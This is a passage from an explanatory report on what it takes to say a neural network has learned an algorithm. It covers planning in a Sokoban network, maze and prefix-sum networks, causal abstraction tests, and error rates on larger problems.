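The last two figures are weak evidence about planning, because those channels hold only the move the network is about to make. For boxes, the path channels did about as well as the probes, since both figures have margins of error of more than two points. The channels' advantage is that anyone can read them directly and trace the filters between them. The player's channels scored lower because they matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was pushing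 one.

When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, much as the maze networks with recall recovered from a swapped state. In examples from Bush and colleagues, it also found a new route after a wall appeared across the old one. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it kept its longer plan in two of the five examples they show. On those two levels, its final plan depended on its earlier one, so the network was not path independent.

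### Larger boards

Guez and colleagues found that increasing the number of boxes to seven, on boards of the same size, lowered success by only 3.5 percent. Testing the network on larger boards required changing it, because its final layers accept only one board size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a small readout that works on boards of any size. The readout chose the same move as the original layers 78 percent of the time.

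The researchers then tested the network on a public collection of levels. It solved 45 percent of those that fit within 10×10, 19 percent of those with one side longer than 10, and 13 percent of those with both sides longer. The larger levels may also have been harder in other ways, and the imperfect readout may have caused some of the failures. Zigzag levels isolate the effect of distance better, because the boxes only have to be pushed along long, winding lanes. The network solved these up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, no matter how many turns it could spend without moving.

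The 2025 study found the cause in the path channels, where the marks fade as a route gets longer. On a 40×40 board, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each square passed on 90 percent of the signal, for example, 21 percent would be left after 15 squares and 1.5 percent after 40. Routes on the training boards were short enough that the fading did not matter.

Multiplying the filters that update the state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 and one 40×40 level. The main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop and values elsewhere change erratically. The deep thinking networks had the same difficulty keeping signals from fading without making the state unstable.

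The repair supports the explanation that fading caused the failures. However, strengthening only the filters of the path channels worked less well, so other parts of the network probably help to maintain a plan. The direction of each step is right on a board of any size, but training set the strength of each step for short routes, so the procedure did not work at every size even once it was known.

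### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. They also could not explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan. On one medium-difficulty level, the network keeps swapping two boxes on and off the same target.

Researchers also disagree about whether to call the procedure a search. Bush and colleagues describe it as a search that runs forward from boxes and backward from targets in parallel, though their evidence is mainly individual examples. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as producing several plans, estimating how good each one is, and choosing the best. They concluded with low confidence that the network does not do this, because they found no estimate of each plan's value. Later work partly filled this gap by showing that the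 network can represent two competing routes at once and settle on one. But it settles on the route with the stronger signal at the time, and the signal's strength does not reflect how many moves the route takes.

FAR AI's researchers were looking for a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and in 2025 they concluded that this network is one. Their conclusion depends on treating the strength of a route as an estimate of its value, which they acknowledge differs from the usual kind of value estimate.

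### What may not carry over to the maze networks

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and route-extending filters in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so the procedure is not an accident of one training run. But all five networks have the same design and play the same game, and the maze and prefix-sum networks were trained in a different way.

The Sokoban network needs directions because it has to choose moves, while a network trained on labelled mazes only has to mark the pixels on the route. The Sokoban board also changes after every move, which gives the network constant practice in revising a plan, whereas a training maze stays the same throughout a run. The maze networks also have no equivalent of walking in circles, because the researcher decides how many iterations they run.

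The two tasks also favour different procedures. Boxes and targets are natural places to start a Sokoban plan, while a network can find the route through a tree maze by removing dead ends, so the Sokoban results are not evidence that maze networks build routes from both ends. They do show that a convolutional network trained without worked steps can develop separate numbers for each direction at each square, and filters that pass them to neighbouring squares. A maze network could use such numbers to mark which sides of a cell lead only to dead ends.

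## What it takes to say that a network has learned an algorithm

Researchers know more about how the Sokoban network works than about any maze or prefix-sum network, although it does much worse on larger problems than they do. Researchers use the phrase "learning an algorithm" in different ways, and which of these networks fits it better depends on the meaning chosen.

Bansal and colleagues use the word "algorithm" for what is learned by networks that "learn scalable processes from data". Their evidence is accuracy on problems larger than those in training, and they write that some of their networks appear able to solve problems of any size. They also require near-perfect training accuracy, because a network that has learned an algorithm "should work for all training examples".

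Knutson and colleagues ask for "a correct and interpretable algorithm that scales to harder problems". By this definition, a network can fall short only because nobody has worked out what it does. That seems too strict as an account of the network itself, since a sorting program is still an algorithm if nobody can read its code. But understanding the procedure matters for their purpose, which is to find out whether people can trust these networks on new kinds of problems. Their answer for DT-Net is "partially". They acknowledge as limitations that it is unclear what learning an algorithm means and which changes to the test problems are reasonable.

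In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it takes for a system to carry out a particular algorithm. They do not give a precise definition of an algorithm, and they think the notion has clear examples but no sharp boundary.

These positions differ mainly in how much knowledge of the network's internals they require. The four standards of evidence range from correct answers on larger problems to predictable effects of internal changes.

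### Correct answers at larger sizes

A network that solves much larger problems than it was trained on cannot be relying on memorised answers, because a list of solved 9×9 mazes doesn't include the solution to a 59×59 maze. It must also use information from farther away as the problem grows. Bansal and colleagues base their claim that their network "synthesizes a scalable algorithm" mostly on its ability to solve problems much larger than those in its training.

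A network can pass a test on larger problems with a procedure that breaks down just beyond the largest size tested. For example, the maze networks trained with a penalty on long run times would have passed a test that stopped at 33×33, even though their procedure fails on mazes slightly larger than that. Testing on larger problems makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

### The same outputs, including the wrong ones

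A stricter standard requires the network to give the same outputs as a named algorithm, even where the algorithm is wrong. This rules out other methods that agree with the algorithm only when both are right. DT-Net's 98.8 percent agreement with dead-end filling is informative because the test included mazes that dead-end filling gets wrong.

If two procedures always give the same answer, checking a network's outputs cannot show which one it has learned. For example, the left-to-right sweep and the tree method produce identical prefix sums for every string.

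A network could also match the algorithm's mistakes without following any of its steps. Suppose someone ran dead-end filling on many 9×9 mazes with loops and trained an ordinary 30-layer network on the results. The network would learn the mistakes as if they were correct labels and might repeat them on new 9×9 mazes, but it would probably fail on much larger ones. Agreement on mistakes is therefore better evidence if the network never saw such mistakes in training and the agreement holds at several sizes, as it does for DT-Net.

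### The same intermediate steps

The next standard compares the network's internal workings with the algorithm's as each runs. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) makes this comparison for networks trained on textbook graph algorithms. It distinguishes a learned algorithm's effectiveness, or how often it gives the right answer, from its faithfulness, or how closely its internal workings resemble those of the textbook algorithm.

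Their method, neural compilation, produces a network to compare the trained one with. They work out weights that make a network carry out a given algorithm exactly, without any training, and then train other networks of the same design in the usual way. These are graph attention networks, which keep a list of numbers at each point of a graph. At every step, each point updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, combined according to computed attention weights. In the smallest compiled network for Bellman–Ford, an algorithm for finding shortest paths, each point holds four numbers: its distance from the start, whether the search has reached it, the previous point on the path, and its own label. The whole network has about 500 weights.

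Saldyt and Kambhampati studied three algorithms. Breadth-first search spreads out from the start one link at a time. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before trying another. Bellman–Ford repeatedly improves each point's shortest known distance from the start. The table gives average scores on graphs larger than those used in training, for networks trained with and without hints (the algorithm's intermediate states).

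| Algorithm | With hints (%) | Without hints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8 | 98.7 |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| Depth-first search | 11.8 | 16.5 |

Depth-first search is the clear failure, although the networks trained on it scored about 99 percent at the sizes used in training. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that algorithms whose steps must happen one after another are hard for networks to learn through training. To rule out simpler explanations, they lengthened the hints for breadth-first search and simplified those for depth-first search, but the scores barely changed.

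Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness by how well a network predicted the algorithm's intermediate states and how closely its attention weights matched those of the compiled network. The trained networks scored reasonably on both measures only near the start of a run. Even the breadth-first networks, which were nearly always right, soon departed from the algorithm's steps. Across the trained networks, Saldyt and Kambhampati found no strong relationship between effectiveness and faithfulness.

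The effective networks may still have learned a different correct algorithm, since the compiled network represents only one way to do the task. Saldyt and Kambhampati also point out that a network may hold the right intermediate state in a form that its output layers fail to decode. For Bellman–Ford, the usual design has no natural way to add link lengths into the state, so a trained network probably handles distances somewhere else. When they gave the network a way to add them, the average score rose from 86.6 to 90.7 percent, but the best score hardly changed.

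The compiled weights were exactly right at first, but further training lowered the average scores for the two compiled algorithms to about 81 and 82 percent. The scores varied widely with the order of the training examples. A design that can represent an algorithm exactly may therefore be unlikely to learn it, or even to keep it during further training.

A network can meet this standard without using the steps in its state to produce its answer. One part of the state could carry out dead-end filling while the answer came from another part that had fitted an unrelated pattern. Anyone reading the state would still find every round in the right order. Training with hints makes this a practical concern because it rewards a network for producing the intermediate values whether or not the answer depends on them.

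### The effects of internal changes

To find out whether the answer depends on an intermediate value, researchers can change the value and see what happens. Causal abstraction turns this into a precise standard. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network's internal state. A function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω translates changes to one into changes to the other. The requirement is

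τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

For every change that ω can translate, changing the network, running the network and translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example with four input bits. The algorithm first checks whether x₁ equals x₂ and whether x₃ equals x₄, then outputs 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they differ. In their network, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂. No single unit represents whether x₁ equals x₂, so under the translation, the first answer is "yes" when those two units have the same value. Two more units represent whether x₃ equals x₄ in the same way.

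On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the first pair of bits matches and the second does not, so the output is 0. Researchers then replace the numbers in the first two units with those from a run on 1, 0, 1, 1, where the first pair does not match. With "no" for both pairs, the algorithm should output 1, and the network does output 1. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Researchers usually report the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

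This standard rules out intermediate values that the network computes but never uses, because swapping them would leave the output unchanged. The experiments on the Sokoban network's planned moves used this kind of test, but on parts of a plan and not a complete algorithm.

The same test could distinguish between procedures that a prefix-sum network might use. If each cell repeatedly adds its input bit to its left neighbour's current value, flipping one settled cell should produce a single error that moves along the string and disappears after the last cell. In a trained network, the error might move several cells per iteration. If the network instead computed each output bit from the input alone, no error would travel along the string.

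A network can pass a causal test and still fail on larger problems. Changes to the Sokoban network's plan often had the expected effects, but its plans still faded on large boards. A causal test can identify the procedure a network follows, but finding out how far that procedure works requires testing the network on larger problems. A network that lacks the algorithm can also pass a causal test if researchers choose the translation τ after the fact.

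### Whether everything runs every algorithm

Philosophers discussed this problem long before anyone applied it to trained networks. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton. A rock, for example, is always changing slightly, so it passes through different physical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we count s₁ and s₃ as A, and s₂ and s₄ as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, and so runs an automaton that alternates between A and B. If this is enough to run an automaton, we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it runs one.

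Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had left out most of what running an automaton involves. The system must also make the right transitions in situations that did not occur, and from all of the automaton's states, including those that a given run never visits. Putnam's grouping covers only one history of the rock and does not establish what the rock would have done from a different starting state. Chalmers also proposed describing computations by automata whose states have several parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

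Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker claim that avoids this objection. He argued that, over a limited period, every such system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on one particular run. Bishop was asking whether a computer could have mental states. His claim is less of a problem for networks that solve mazes, because the question there is what the network will do on other mazes, and one completed run doesn't show that.

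However, Chalmers's conditions do not remove the difficulty for neural networks if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states and that, at every layer, each possible output can be produced by some internal state.

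These two assumptions show how the translation can carry out the algorithm itself. Since each internal state belongs to only one input, a complicated enough translation can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's intermediate values. When someone changes one of those values, the translation can supply an internal state that makes the rest of the network give the predicted output. This result is stronger than Putnam's because it also covers what would happen after such changes.

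The networks in this report can easily meet the condition about different inputs. A prefix sum determines its input, since each input bit is the sum modulo 2 of two neighbouring output bits. Any state from which the correct prefix sum can be read therefore identifies the whole string. On mazes, recall supplies the original problem alongside the state at every iteration. A recurrent network whose states merge exactly, as in van Rossem and Saxe's theory, fails the condition because different strings lead to the same state.

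Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily training finds such translations. In one experiment, language models had to name which of two people in a sentence receives something from the other. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible enough translation, swaps had the predicted effect almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights. When the translation was limited to rotating or reflecting the state, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

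The simplest response is to allow only simple translations. But Sutter and colleagues note that networks may store some information in complicated ways, which simple translations would miss. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

Another solution is to test the translation on new cases. Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The translation failed on the new names, but it should have worked on them too if it had captured how the model works.

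Networks that solve problems of any size allow an especially demanding version of this test. A convolutional network keeps the same kind of list of numbers at every cell, so researchers could fit one translation for a single cell on 9×9 mazes and apply it unchanged to every cell of a 59×59 maze. It would be hard for a translation that uses only one cell's numbers to solve the maze by itself, and one that had merely memorised small mazes would fail on large ones. The Sokoban experiments come close to this, because the researchers could read much of the plan from the numbers at each square. If the same translation predicted the effects of changes at every position and at several sizes, it would be hard to argue that the translation, rather than the network, was solving the problem.

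### Whether there is one right description

Even with a restricted translation, several algorithms may fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check a very large number of possible explanations. In one network, which computed the parity of two bits with two hidden layers of three units each, they found 85 parts that could each do the task alone. Each part could be read as a circuit of logic gates in, on average, about 536 consistent ways. They also started from two different algorithms and tested whether the network implemented them, using interchange interventions. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network.

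As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. Preferring the simplest interpretation still left more than one candidate.

These networks had to handle only four different inputs, apart from some added noise, which constrains an explanation much less than a task with strings of any length does. Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations fell as they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to four. Requiring one explanation to hold for every position and problem size might also reduce the number, but their experiments did not test this.

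A network may also have learned an algorithm even if there is no single correct answer about which one. Dead-end filling and the rule that marks empty sides can label the same cells in the same order, but they differ in what the network stores and in how it would recover after someone changed its state. If two descriptions agree on every output and on the effect of every change researchers can make, it is unclear what would make only one of them true. Méloux and colleagues mention the practical view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. On that view, several explanations can be acceptable.

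### A few wrong pixels

An algorithm should be exactly right, and the maze networks sometimes are not. In Bansal and colleagues' test on 201×201 mazes, 20 of the 26 failures had only one wrong pixel, and at most 62 of 16.6 million pixels were wrong, or about 4 per million. The networks could be running a correct procedure with occasional errors, like a computer with faulty memory, or they could be running an approximation that gets worse as mazes grow.

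The pattern of errors suggests that they are slips. Each cell of a maze covers 2×2 pixels, and dead-end filling opens or closes whole cells, so a wrong decision about a cell, or running out of time before closing one, would make all four pixels wrong. In the 20 single-pixel failures, the other three pixels in the cell were right. Taking the majority value in each cell would therefore correct all 20 and raise the score from 74 to at least 94 percent, although this would add a step that the network had not learned.

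The share of mazes solved can also be used to estimate how often a network gets a single cell wrong. If each of N cells goes wrong independently with probability q, the share solved is S = (1 − q)^N, so q is about −ln(S)/N. The table gives this estimate for Bansal and colleagues' networks with recall and the progressive loss.

| Maze size | Cells | Mazes solved (%) | Errors per million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
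| 13×13 | 169 | 99.88 | 7.1 |
| 59×59 | 3,481 | 97.3 | 7.9 |
| 201×201 | 40,401 | 74 | 7.5 |

The rate hardly changes as the number of cells grows by a factor of 239, as we would expect if the networks made occasional errors. The close match is partly luck, because the margins of error are wide and the largest mazes may have been tested on a different set of networks.

The error rate also seems to vary between networks. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 3,000 iterations on 1,000 mazes of up to 99×99. At 7.5 errors per million cells, it should have failed on about 28 of them, but it failed on none. Bansal and colleagues show an 801×801 maze that their network solved, though a network with that error rate would have less than a 1 percent chance of solving a maze that size. Some networks must therefore do better than the average, perhaps because a longer run removes some of the errors.

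For prefix sums, by contrast, the same calculation gives an error rate that rises with length, from about 8 per million bits on 48-bit strings to 57 on 512-bit strings. For networks trained without the progressive loss, it rises from 6 to 76. If any bit could go wrong at any iteration and then stayed wrong, the rate would grow with the number of iterations, which was nine to ten times as high for 512 bits. The observed increases, about 7-fold and 12-fold, are close to that. But these figures are averages over several networks, and one or two bad ones could account for the rise. The increase is also not inevitable, since Esteves and colleagues trained ten networks of this design and got almost perfect results on 512 bits.

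Comparing the slips to faulty hardware is imperfect, because memory faults are random, while a trained network normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same maze. Its errors come from slightly wrong weights, from rounding, or from some arrangement of walls that the repeated step handles wrongly. In the last case, the network would have a rule with a rare exception, like the adding networks that failed on long carries.

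To help decide between these explanations, researchers could run each failed maze again from other starting states, in more precise arithmetic, and as a mirror image. If the wrong pixels moved or disappeared, they would be slips. If the same part of the maze failed every time, the learned rule would be wrong for that arrangement. Researchers could also test whether errors grow with the problem by counting wrong pixels per cell, first varying the depth of the side branches while keeping the maze size fixed, then varying the maze size while keeping the depth fixed. An approximation that fades with distance, as the Sokoban plans do, should get worse as the branches get deeper.

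A network could make errors at a constant rate and still have learned an algorithm. Ordinary computers occasionally make errors, and people still say that they run algorithms. But a computer's behaviour can be compared with its program. A network has no such program, so people need evidence of what it was doing the rest of the time before they can call a wrong pixel a mistake in carrying out an algorithm.

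### Procedures and fitted patterns

A network can both learn an algorithm and fit its training distribution. Fitting the training distribution means giving the right answers on problems like the training examples, and a network can do this by following a procedure such as dead-end filling, which solves every 9×9 training maze.

The more useful question is which features of the training problems the procedure depends on. Dead-end filling works on mazes of any size, provided they have no loops. DT-Net also depends to some extent on starting at a dead end, for no known reason. A network can therefore follow a recognisable algorithm while still relying on an incidental feature of its training examples, which is a reasonable way to understand Knutson and colleagues' "partially".

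A network's design affects which procedures it can easily learn. The Gradient describes a theorem that a network needs fewer examples to learn a task if its structure closely matches the steps of an algorithm for that task. The DT-Recall network applies the same local rule at every cell, repeats it as often as necessary, and receives the original problem at every step. Dead-end filling has the same form. Bansal and colleagues write that their network synthesises an algorithm "autonomously", which is true of what the repeated step does, since nobody told the network to close dead ends. But much of what lets the step work on problems of any size was already part of the design.

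### Using a learned step for another task

If a network's repeated step is a general procedure, it might also be useful for other tasks. Success on them would be further evidence that the step does more than fit one set of labels.

There is little evidence on whether a trained network would use the same weights for steps that two algorithms share. Some algorithms clearly do have steps in common. In Saldyt and Kambhampati's compiled programs, breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford use the same rule to record which points the search has reached, and differ mainly in how they choose the previous point on the path. But Saldyt and Kambhampati put the shared rule there by hand, so it doesn't show what a network would learn from training. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) provides tools for finding the parts of a graph network that carry out a particular computation, which could help to answer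 the question.

One way to reuse a prefix-sum network without more training is to feed its output back in as a new problem, which gives the prefix sum of a prefix sum. This should work about as well as the first run, because the prefix sums of random strings are also random strings. But a person, rather than the network, controls when the routine runs again.

A better test would be to freeze the repeated block of a trained maze network and train only new input and output layers for a related task, such as marking every cell that lies on a loop. Dead-end filling is a large part of solving this task, since it removes every branch that leads nowhere. Researchers would also have to train the same new layers around a frozen block with random weights, to check that the new layers were not solving the task alone. If the trained block did much better, even on mazes much larger than the new training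 examples, the network would have learned a step that is useful for more than predicting its original labels.
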